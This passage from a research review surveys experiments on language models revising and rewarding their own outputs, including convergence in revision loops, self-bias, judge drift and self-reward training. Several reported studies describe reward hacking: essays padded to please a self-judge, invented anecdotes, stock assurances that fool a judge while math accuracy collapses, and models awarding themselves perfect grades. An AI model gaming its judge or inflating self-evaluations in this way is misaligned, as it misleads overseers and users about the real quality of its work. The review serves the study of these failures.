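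The fixed points are not completely stable. At temperature zero, all 50 abstracts came back unchanged in at least one round, yet four of them changed in the tenth. Revision was therefore not fully deterministic, since a deterministic process would never change a text it had already returned unchanged. At the default temperature, 47 abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 28 did in the last round. The texts settle into a narrow range of near-identical versions, and small edits keep switching them from one version to another.

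The prompt also encouraged GPT-5.5 to stop by instructing it to preserve every claim and number, keep any sentence that was already optimal and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. A model that follows these instructions should eventually run out of edits. A request to make a story more vivid has no such end point, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for creative writing.

There is much less evidence on quality. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten abstracts, and picked the tenth every time. It gave the final versions an average of 5.0 out of 5 for clarity, conciseness and scientific style. Most of the editing happened in the first round, but the conciseness score rose by only 0.3 points in that round and by 0.8 over the other nine. The later edits may have been small but effective. Gemini may also have favoured whichever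 version it was shown last; Wu and colleagues do not mention shuffling them.

These results show that each abstract settles, but not that the abstracts become more alike. Wu and colleagues describe the end points as texts that the model prefers. A stronger test would start from several different drafts of the same abstract. If GPT-5.5 has a strong preferred style, the drafts should move towards each other as well as settle.

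### Rising scores and falling quality

An experiment with older models shows that a loop can settle without improving the writing. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. GPT-3.5 judged each essay, giving written feedback and a score from 1 to 10 on a rubric that covered grammar, depth, detail and style. GPT-3.5 also acted as the author, using the feedback to rewrite the essay. The experiment ran for five rounds.

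The researchers then hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities to apply the same rubric. Three raters read each essay, and no rater read two versions of the same essay.

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the five rounds, GPT-3.5's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round, which is a case of reward hacking without any training.

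The two sets of scores rose together only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few rounds.

One of the published examples is an essay about leading a school choral speaking team. GPT-3.5's feedback was to reflect more deeply. From the second revision onwards, GPT-3.5 kept the story word for word and changed only the ending. It cut the student's closing joke about finishing in the top three and added several sentences about empathy, inclusion and leadership.

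GPT-3.5's average score for this essay rose from 5.8 to 8.6 after two revisions, then alternated between 8.0 and 8.6. The third revision was identical to the second but scored 0.6 points lower on average, so differences between the scores at this stage partly reflected noise.

#### The judge's context

GPT-3.5's scores changed even though its weights did not. Pan and colleagues also had it score each essay in a fresh conversation, without the earlier drafts and feedback, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. The same model therefore scored the same essay differently depending on what else was in the prompt, so freezing a judge's weights doesn't guarantee steady taste if its context keeps changing.

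The researchers varied whether each role saw one or three earlier rounds. When both roles saw the same number, GPT-3.5's scores were clearly higher than the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues suggest that a writer and judge with the same context misread the rubric in the same way, so the writer makes exactly the changes that the judge overrates. A simpler explanation is that the judge raises its scores when its context shows the writer following its advice. That should also have inflated the scores when the judge had three rounds in its context and the writer had one, but no significant gap appeared in that setting. This is only weak evidence against the simpler explanation, because 23 essays are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

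GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem. It overrated its middle drafts, but the human scores began to rise again in later rounds.

Human ratings of single essays can still miss serious faults. For example, GPT-4 recommended adding personal anecdotes to a student's essay about happiness. It then invented a memory of a lonely semester at college and, a round later, a best friend called Lisa who was a successful lawyer, and its feedback praised the personal touch. A rater who saw only the finished essay could not have known that these details were missing from the original.

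### Self-bias over repeated revisions

Scores can also drift away from quality on tasks with clearer standards. Xu and colleagues had six models translate sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English and then revise their translations repeatedly. Self-bias grew in all six. To check the automatic measure of quality, a graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before any revision and after ten rounds.

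| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's ratings showed no measurable improvement in quality, so the growth in self-bias came mainly from the models' rising scores. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes as one about four rats that had developed it. Two revisions changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but left these errors in place. GPT-4's own score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

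The loop makes rising scores very likely because it keeps a revision only if the model scores it higher than the previous version. Suppose revisions never changed the quality, and the model's scoring errors were random from one version to the next. After ten revisions, the version kept would be the one with the largest of 11 random errors, which is about 1.6 standard deviations above average. Self-bias can therefore grow even if the model does not favour its own work.

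Another test suggests that the models did favour their own style. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each paraphrased 100 translations by a different system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. Paraphrasing lowered the quality, but all three models' scores became more generous relative to quality. The test involved no repeated selection, so accumulated errors can't explain the result.

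Some qualities did improve. According to UniEval, an automatic measure of writing quality, the Yoruba translations became more fluent and easier to understand over the rounds. In a second task, models had to write a text that included about 30 given words. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that included all of them rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round, then levelled off. GPT-3.5's own estimate of its progress rose much faster, so it overrated an improvement that was real.

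Accurate outside feedback made the translation loop work. Xu and colleagues used a separate model that had access to a human translation and marked the location, type and severity of each error without supplying the correction. Translations then improved steadily over five rounds. In the example about the mice, GPT-4 produced a nearly correct sentence after two revisions. It could fix the errors once the feedback located them, so its main weakness was finding them.

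Larger models also resisted self-bias better. LLaMA2-70B's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing. In all these loops, the model was given only the most recent text or feedback, so self-bias can grow without the long shared history that made reward hacking worse in the essay study.

### A hundred rounds of creative writing

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, ran much longer loops with GPT-4.1. In each of 100 tasks, the model received four unrelated sentences and had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, ending each paragraph with one of the sentences. The researchers compared Self-Refine, in which GPT-4.1 criticised its drafts in words, with a loop in which it saw only its earlier drafts and a score from 1 to 10 for each. GPT-4.1 scored each draft itself by comparing it with a reference passage.

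The two loops had similar coherence scores at first. When the researchers extended both from 50 rounds to 100, the scores in the Self-Refine loop levelled off and then declined, while those in the score-only loop kept improving.

Song and colleagues think Self-Refine probably declined because its prompt kept getting longer. But length alone can't explain the decline, because the score-only loop also kept its earlier drafts, and it performed worse when the researchers limited its memory to the last three rounds. The written criticism may also have done some harm. A mistaken criticism gives the model a specific bad instruction that can stay in the prompt for many rounds, whereas a low score leaves it free to try something else.

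Unlike in the essay study, the model's own scores reflected the decline. This may be partly because the judge compared the text with the same reference passage in every round.

The researchers compared the finished passages using AlpacaEval, in which a language model, not a human reader, picks the better of two texts, with a correction for length. After 50 rounds, passages from the score-only loop won 86% of comparisons with those from Self-Refine and 94% against the highest-scoring of 50 independent drafts. By this measure, building on earlier attempts worked far better than best-of-n selection.

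Self-Refine still beat a single draft with all three open-weight models, including the one that the researchers tested both with and without extended reasoning. With Phi-4, it also narrowly beat the score-only loop, winning 52% of comparisons. The decline in the GPT-4.1 experiment came only after dozens of rounds, far more than most people would use to revise a short passage.

### Convergence without a judge

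Revision loops combine rewriting with judgment, and either could make the text settle. Some experiments repeat the rewriting with no judge at all.

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a text prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers chose 100 starting prompts to be as different as possible and ran each at seven temperatures, which gave 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

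The runs ended in a few familiar scenes, which Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music". These included stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms and city streets at night. One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a peace deal, passed through pictures of people reading in a library and ended with a luxurious red room.

The runs clearly share themes, but the reported count of 12 dominant motifs is only a rough estimate. It comes from k-means clustering, which divides data into however many groups the researcher requests, and a rule of thumb for choosing that number. When applied to the 100 runs at a single temperature, the same procedure gave about 14 to 20 groups. All 700 runs together can't contain fewer motifs than 100 of them, so the count depends partly on the method. Some of the groups are also broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic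 light.

No step in Hintze and colleagues' loop compares two images or rejects one, although they describe their systems as judging their own creative work. A short description leaves out most of a picture, and the generator fills in the rest, probably with whatever was common in its training data. After enough rounds, these defaults can replace nearly everything specific to the starting prompt. Psychologists have found a similar effect when people pass a story along a chain from memory, because each person changes it towards what they expect.

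How far the descriptions moved from round to round depended much more on the describing model than on the generator. Across 16 combinations of four generators and four describing models, the choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation, compared with 0.2% for the choice of generator.

The motifs are not permanent either. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, some loops of up to 1,000 rounds settled on a generic motif after about 100 rounds, then suddenly switched to a different one several hundred rounds later. These runs would have looked permanently settled in a study that stopped after 100 rounds.

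A loop of this kind can also change who appears in the pictures. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used prompts and photographs of people doing activities or showing emotions. Over repeated rounds, the people in the images tended to become younger and, mainly in the pictures of emotions, more often looked female, although no judge had expressed a preference for either change.

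#### Repeated changes to a program

Programs allow a more exact test because researchers can count how many different ones a loop produces. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model make 300 successive changes to a short program that controlled an agent on a grid. They accepted every valid change, even if it didn't improve the program. They also counted distinct structures, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right.

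Of 150 runs with 50 differently worded instructions, 87% visited fewer than 20 structures. The table shows averages over 30 further runs for each of four instructions, all with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The last row gives results for a standard algorithm that replaces random parts of the program.

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
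| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| Random replacement, no language model | About 270 | About 143 |

The random algorithm found many more structures under the same rules, so the small programming language didn't force the model to repeat itself. But the model matched the random algorithm when asked for "exploratory modifications", so convergence is not inevitable. Convergence was also hard to predict from the wording of the instructions, since instructions with similar meanings sometimes gave very different results.

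The choice of model also made a large difference. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only six distinct programs, all with the same structure. In another, GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced a new program at every step. Gurkan and colleagues ran each of these models only once per instruction, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

Many runs fell into short cycles. In one typical example, the model spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs. Gurkan and colleagues cite earlier research on repeated paraphrasing that found the same alternation between two versions. A researcher who compares only consecutive versions could mistake such a cycle for continuing change. Comparing each version with all the earlier ones would reveal the repetition.

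A revision loop that settles is therefore weak evidence that the model is moving towards work it considers better. To separate the effect of judging from that of repeated rewriting, a researcher could have the same model paraphrase a text for the same number of rounds, without criticising it or trying to improve it. If the paraphrased and revised texts end up with the same style, the judging probably contributed little to that style.

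### Why revision helps in some studies and hurts in others

GPT-5.5's abstracts seem to improve under revision, while GPT-3.5's essays get worse. The two tasks reward different things, so the results conflict less than they appear to. Revising an abstract mostly means making fixed content clearer and shorter. Human raters in the essay study also saw steady improvement in grammar and punctuation, the closest equivalent to this. The essays declined in depth, detail and style, where the writer could add material and had only the judge's taste to guide it.

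The instructions also differed in whether they encouraged changes. GPT-5.5 could return an abstract unchanged, and its prompt discouraged needless edits. In the essay study, the judge had to offer feedback in every round, so the writer always had a reason to change something, even when the essay was already finished. One would expect this arrangement to produce additions like the extra sentences about leadership at the end of the choral speaking essay.

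Stronger models probably do better. GPT-4 did less reward hacking than GPT-3.5, and self-bias levelled off in the largest LLaMA2 model. GPT-5.5 is much stronger than any of these, so the 2024 results are likely to overstate the problem for current models. The size of the overstatement is hard to estimate because the GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.5 experiments differ in task, prompt and raters as well as model.

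The choice of rater could account for much of the remaining difference. If the essay study had used only the judge inside the loop, it would have reported a success. GPT-3.5's scores agreed well with human ones when it read each essay in a fresh conversation. Gemini was outside GPT-5.5's loop, which makes its ratings more credible. But its perfect average scores call for caution, because the judge in the study by Tutone and colleagues also gave full marks to AI stories that people rated much lower.

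The two studies disagree mainly about later rounds of revision. In the essay study, most of the improvement that human raters saw came from the first revision, and GPT-5.5 did most of its editing of the abstracts in the first round too. The only evidence that later rounds helped the abstracts is one model's opinion of ten texts.

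## Experiments with self-reward on chat and checkable tasks

Self-reward training changes a model's weights to fit its own verdicts on its drafts, so a bias in one round affects the drafts, and sometimes the judging, in every later round. Most experiments train chat assistants on requests for advice, explanations, plans and short pieces of writing. Others use mathematics problems, where researchers can use an answer key to see exactly when quality falls.

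### Judges trained on their own verdicts

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues reported that Llama 2 70B became a better writer and a better judge by training on scores it had given its own answers. Only the last two of their three rounds used self-reward, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs of answers. The first was ordinary training on human seed data.

They measured the model's writing with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They measured its judging by how often it ranked two answers in the same order as human raters. The baseline in the table was trained on the seed answers but not on the examples of judging.

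| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length (round 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not reported | 65.1% | Not reported |
| Round 1 (seed data) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1 |
| Round 2 (self-reward) | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.42 |
| Round 3 (self-reward) | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.34 |

Most of the judge's improvement came before self-reward began. The seed examples of judging raised its agreement with human rankings by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-reward added 3 more. The test had only 541 examples, so part of the 3-point gain could be chance. The wording of the judge's prompt mattered far more. When the researchers gave the baseline a different five-point scale, its agreement fell from 65.1% to 26.6%.

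The win rate doubled over the two rounds of self-reward, but the answers also became 2.3 times as long, perhaps partly because the rubric gave a point for answering "comprehensively". Length may not explain the whole gain, since the researchers also increasingly preferred the later models to the baseline in blind comparisons on 50 instructions. But people can favour longer answers too. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% over the same two rounds.

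### Why the gains fade

A repetition with a smaller model suggests that longer answers can account for most of the apparent progress. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 4,000 prompts per round. The length-controlled win rate in the table corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

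| | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-reward | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1 |
| Round 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1.24 |
| Round 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 1.58 |
| Round 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 1.85 |

The model improved in every round on the raw measure, but on the length-controlled measure it improved once and then lost most of the gain. Mistral-7B, a weaker starting model, followed the same pattern and finished with a length-controlled rate of 10.7%, the same as when it started.

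One possible cause is that the judge stops improving. The original method trains the model to write better answers but gives it no direct feedback on its judging. Meta-Rewarding, a 2024 successor, also has the model evaluate its own verdicts, so that training can improve its judging. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B without the human seed data, so that neither had outside help. The model's length-controlled win rate was 52.4% before training, 51.3% after the original method and 54.7% after Meta-Rewarding. Training the judge seems to have helped a little, although Ou and colleagues ran both methods as baselines for their own competing method.

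#### Two judges in one model

A model trained with DPO can judge in two ways. Researchers can prompt it for a verdict, or they can calculate its implicit reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here π is the trained model's probability of writing the answer, π_ref is the reference model's, and β is a constant. The implicit reward is high for answers that training has made more likely. If the model had one settled taste, both methods should usually pick the same answer.

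Zhou and colleagues found that the model's prompted verdicts and its implicit reward disagreed on 48 to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance. Half of these comparisons used pairs the model had just trained on. For those pairs, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the previous round's labels, so the new model's prompted verdicts differed from about half of its predecessor's.

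Noise explains this better than very rapid drift in taste. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with standard labels, the prompted Mistral-7B judge was right only about 50% of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing. Random verdicts would disagree with any other set of verdicts half the time, and they reflect no preference that could drift.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the two judges to agree, and used a pair for DPO only when both judges agreed on it. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% for Mistral-7B and from 22.1% to 35.0% for the Instruct version. The method also included a length correction and several versions of the judging prompt. Removing one component at a time from the last round lowered Mistral-7B's result by only 1 to 2.5 points, so no single component explains the improvement.

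When both judges agreed on a pair, their verdict matched the standard label more often than either judge's verdicts did alone. Agreement within one model adds no outside information, but here it helped to filter out guesses. This depends on the two judges making somewhat different mistakes.

#### Answers too similar to learn from

Training on preferences also requires a difference between the chosen answer and the rejected one. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the original method on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. Over the four rounds, the gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size.

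Their explanation starts from the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair, which determines how training changes the weights:

−β · (1 − σ(r)) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)].

The quantity r is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − σ(r) gives more weight to wrongly ranked pairs. The part in square brackets makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the two answers are nearly the same, these changes almost cancel.

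Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracketed part is at most C·‖h₁ − h₂‖, where h₁ and h₂ are the model's internal representations of the two answers and C is a finite number for that pair. If C does not grow as the representations converge, the update shrinks towards zero, so the bound predicts lock-in.

The learning signal weakened during the experiment but did not disappear. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 6.0% before self-reward to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after successive rounds. The length-controlled win rate also rose in every round.

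To keep the chosen and rejected answers different, Wang and colleagues took the rejected answer from the first model whenever its worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst. They also trained a temporary next version of the model and used its best answer as the chosen one if it scored higher. With both changes, the win rate reached 29.4% after two rounds, which took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. Using only the first model's rejected answers gave 29.1% after four rounds. A 2026 version of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the approach also helps in online reinforcement learning on mathematics.

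The repair made little difference to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 32.9% without it and 33.7% with it. The repair may also harm taste, because treating the first model's answers as bad examples in every round pushes later models away from the original style, including any parts worth keeping.

Training worked worse without rejected answers for contrast. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model only on its highest-rated answers, its length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.6% after two rounds, then fell to 6.6% after four. This training loop is the closest to the repeated selection in the theory of a fixed judge, except that the judge also changed.

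### Rewarding a judge for consistency

SERL, a method proposed by Ou and colleagues, trains the judge on its own consistency. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times, reversing the order in half of the comparisons. Each answer's reward depends on the share of comparisons it wins. The judge earns a reward for each verdict that agrees with the overall ranking derived from all its verdicts.

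A few dozen training steps raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 52.4% to 59.9%. GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original in 62.8% of comparisons on news summaries and 61.5% on stories. Without the reward for consistent judging, the AlpacaEval result was 5.4 points lower.

This reward strengthens whatever taste the judge already has. Suppose the judge prefers the more ornate of two stories in 70% of comparisons, so the overall ranking puts that story first. Training then penalises the other 30% of verdicts, even if outside readers would agree with them. The reward can therefore remove random errors but can't correct an error that most verdicts share. The published training curves cover only 48 steps, and over such a short run a judge that was slowly becoming more rigid might look like one that was improving.

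Two biases appeared quickly when the researchers removed their safeguards. When they always presented the answers in the same order, the judge began to favour the second one. Without length controls, summaries grew to over 1,000 tokens within a few rounds, compared with about 600 under the full method. The full method counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives a shorter winner more credit. Even so, the trained model's stories were 21% longer than the original model's.

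### New labels or a frozen judge

A judge can also change without learning from its own verdicts. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to write difficult tasks (the Challenger) and another to answer them (the Solver). A separate reward model, the judge, scored the answers. In each of ten rounds, the researchers trained the Challenger, then the Solver, then the judge. The judge's training labels came from how the loop had produced each answer.

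The judge learned from two types of pairs of answers. In the first, the Solver's answer is labelled better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer well. In the second, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. This combined answer is labelled better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

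Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an outside judge, often disagreed with the second rule. It preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of pairs in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth, so for the first three rounds this rule's labels taught the judge being trained preferences that Opus mostly rejected. Later, Opus preferred the combined answer in about 70 to 80% of pairs. Its agreement with the first rule fell from 87.9% to about 66%, which Chu and colleagues attribute to harder tasks on which neither role did well.

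The loop improved anyway. The table gives average benchmark scores for the 4B model.

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| With a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| With an updated judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training with a frozen judge produced most of the gain. For about three rounds, the Solver improved about as much with the frozen judge as with an updated one. Its progress with the frozen judge then levelled off, while with the updated judge it was still improving when the experiment ended in the tenth round. Chu and colleagues infer that the Solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish.

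In J-Zero's subtitle, "zero data" means that the loop uses no outside tasks or labels. The loop is still strongly anchored, because its judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preference data. J-Zero therefore doesn't show that a model could develop a good judge from its own opinions.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge frozen and gets new information from documents instead. It starts with three copies of one model. One copy, the Challenger, reads a Wikipedia article and writes an open-ended task about it. The judge reads the same article and writes a rubric for the task. The Solver doesn't see the article and has to search for the information it needs.

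The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver satisfies half of the rubric on average, which discourages trivial or impossible tasks. The researchers ran three rounds on each of three models. GPT-5.4 mini graded the results on eight open-ended benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 |
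| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 |

Scores on the one creative-writing benchmark rose by 3.5 to 5.4 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on about 9,000 curated prompts, with the same frozen judge, lowered that score for two of the three models.

The frozen judge still had weaknesses that training could exploit. Kwan and colleagues removed two safeguards from the Qwen3-8B loop, one at a time. Without a penalty for long answers, the average score after three rounds was 32.8, below the original model's 37.7. The model had cut its reasoning short to leave room for longer visible answers, and training eventually collapsed. Without checks that each task was clear and related to the article, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks and the score ended at 37.4. Both versions stayed close to the full method for the first two rounds, so a shorter experiment would not have revealed these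 problems.

J-Zero and SCOPE seem to reach different conclusions about whether a frozen judge is enough, but SCOPE stopped after three rounds, about when J-Zero's frozen-judge version began to level off. SCOPE's gains for OLMo-3-7B were already shrinking, from 5.1 points in the first round to 0.6 in the third.

A frozen Challenger can also cause a plateau. When Kwan and colleagues also froze the Challenger after the first round, Qwen3-8B gained 0.8 points over the next two rounds instead of 3.4, because the tasks had become too easy. In J-Zero's frozen-judge version, the Challenger was still being trained, so the frozen judge is the more likely cause of that plateau.

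### When there is an answer key

Benchmarks for open-ended tasks rely on another model's taste, so they might miss a decline which that model fails to detect. Mathematics avoids this problem because answers can be checked against a key. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After each solution, the current model was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". The training did not use the answer key.

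At first this worked almost as well as training with the answer key, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, because the writer had learned to produce solutions that the judge rated highly even when they were wrong. The solutions filled up with stock assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and many repeated the final answer many times.

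Freezing the judge would probably not have prevented this. An updated Qwen3 judge and a frozen copy gave similar results in the shorter runs, and with two other frozen judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy had already peaked and begun to fall. The researchers also tried a panel, averaging the verdicts of the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the writer found phrases that most of the panel accepted.

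A small amount of outside information did help. Accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the problems, and it declined only slightly when they did so for 1%. At their batch size of 96 problems, 1% is about one problem per training step.

The form of the reward may explain why so little was enough. If persuasive wording raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%, the reward rises by about 0.1. If the judge has seen the true answer and gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.1%, the reward is about −6.9. One exposed error can therefore lower the reward by about as much as 70 successful tricks raise it. The model learns from this penalty only if at least one of its six solutions to the problem does better, since training compares each solution with the group's average.

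Checking one part of the reward against known answers may not keep the self-judged part reliable. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on reading comprehension with a two-part reward. One part checked the answer against a key, and the other was the model's own verdict on whether the text supported the answer. Adding the self-judged part raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test of faithfulness to a given text. But on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, it lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

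#### Rewarding the most common answer

A simpler form of self-reward uses a majority vote instead of having the model read and judge its own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each problem 32 times. They treated its most common final answer as correct and rewarded every solution that reached it. This works at first because a mathematics model's most common answer is right more often than a typical single attempt.

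At its best, the training roughly doubled accuracy on held-out competition problems. On DAPO, a difficult set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its original distribution. The model then wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer for every problem.

This reward resembles the idealised loop of Fu and colleagues, in which a model prefers whatever it is already most likely to write. Their theory predicts a single answer for each prompt. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so it can get the maximum reward more easily by giving the same answer to all of them, without doing any mathematics.

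When the researchers trained on only the 30 problems of one competition, the model also came to give nearly the same answer every time it attempted a problem, but its accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that it settled on an answer to each problem before it could learn the universal shortcut. Once all 32 attempts agree, they all receive the same reward, so training stops changing the model.

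They found three ways to reduce the risk of collapse on the large set:

- Keeping 1% of the problems, about 170, as a test with known answers showed when to stop.
- Training only on the third of problems where the original model's attempts agreed most often delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data.
- Taking the majority answers from the original model, and never updating them, kept training stable with similar accuracy.

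Unlike the frozen judges that failed in the experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, these successful fixed answers stay the same whatever the writer produces. A frozen judge reads each new solution, so the writer can still change its verdict by changing the wording.

#### Models that write their own grades

The most direct way for a model to raise its own score is to give itself a higher grade. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would do this on sentiment classification, arithmetic and summarisation. Each model produced an answer and graded it. In one condition that grade was the reward, while in another the model still graded itself but an outside evaluation determined the reward.

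When the models' reward was the grade they gave themselves, they soon awarded perfect tens while their accuracy stalled or collapsed. Grade inflation was greatest in summarisation. Mistral learned arithmetic but also inflated its grades. When the grades did not affect the reward, the models were still overconfident but inflated their grades much less.

This result occurs because writing "10" always gets the maximum reward, whereas writing a better summary raises the reward only as far as the model's ability allows. Yuan and colleagues' design is less exposed to this problem because it trains the model on the answers it scored, not on the scores. Comparing drafts with each other removes the incentive, since giving every draft a ten ranks none above the others. Under either design, the writer can still learn to produce text that the judge favours even when it is no better.

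### What carries over to taste

The ways of raising a score without improving the work should carry over to fiction, because none of them depends on there being a right answer. A model can make a story longer, more ornate or more emphatic about its own significance, just as it can assert more strongly that a solution is correct. A judge of fiction may be easier to persuade, because it has no calculation to check. The greater grade inflation in summarisation is consistent with this, although the three tasks also differed in other ways.

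The repairs are harder to transfer to story writing. A school mathematics problem has the same correct answer for every reader, but readers may disagree about which of two story endings is better. Human judgments could still serve as an anchor, but the 1% that was almost enough for GSM8K can't be used to estimate how many a story-writing loop would need. It would probably need more, because the labels would be noisier.

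SCOPE's anchor has a similar limit. Its rubrics worked best when they contained specific facts from the source article, such as dates and names. When a 4B model replaced an 8B model as the rubric writer, it often left such facts out, and the average benchmark score fell by 2.8 points. Varying the size of the model that applied the rubric from 4B to 32B changed the score by only 0.7 points. A story written from a one-line prompt has no source article, so its rubric is more likely to contain only general criteria that almost any competent draft can satisfy.

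Majority voting no longer has any justification. If 20 of 32 drafts end with a reconciliation, that shows only which ending the model writes most often.

The chat experiments also provide little evidence about whether a judge's taste stayed the same. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over two rounds of self-reward. The judge could have changed its verdict on as few as 3% of the pairs, or on as many as 40% if the two versions made entirely different mistakes. The researchers would have had to compare the two sets of verdicts pair by pair to know how many changed.

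In the discussion of *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a commenter argued that even if a model graded summaries honestly by its own idea of good style, it would adapt to its own aesthetics instead of people's. The research team agreed and added that, if the model's taste is itself the problem, there is no better underlying reward to recover. A researcher can check an inflated grade in arithmetic against the correct answer, but can only compare a judgment of style with someone else's taste.

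## Experiments with self-reward on creative writing

Stories have no correct answer to check against, so a self-reward loop for fiction has to rely on a judge's taste throughout. In Rubric Curriculum RL, Motwani and colleagues' story-writing loop, the judge is a frozen copy of the model being trained, and human readers preferred the trained model's stories. Four other experiments used separate models as judges. They show which tricks a writing model learns when the reward is a judge model's approval, and how developers try to prevent them.

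### Thirteen criteria, one at a time

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 1,300 steps on 200 prompts that the model had written after analysing existing short stories. For each prompt, the frozen copy compared all 28 pairs of the eight stories on each criterion in use, so each story had a separate win rate for each criterion.

The first criterion is whether the story follows the prompt. A new criterion is added every 100 steps, in this order: plot, character, tension, showing rather than telling, emotional resonance, thematic subtlety, pacing, atmosphere, dialogue, openings and endings, narrative voice, and originality.

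At step 250, for example, three criteria are in use. The newest always has half the weight, so the weights are 25%, 25% and 50%. Suppose a story wins six of its seven comparisons on following the prompt, four on plot and two on character. Its reward is

0.25 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 4/7 + 0.5 × 2/7 = 0.5,

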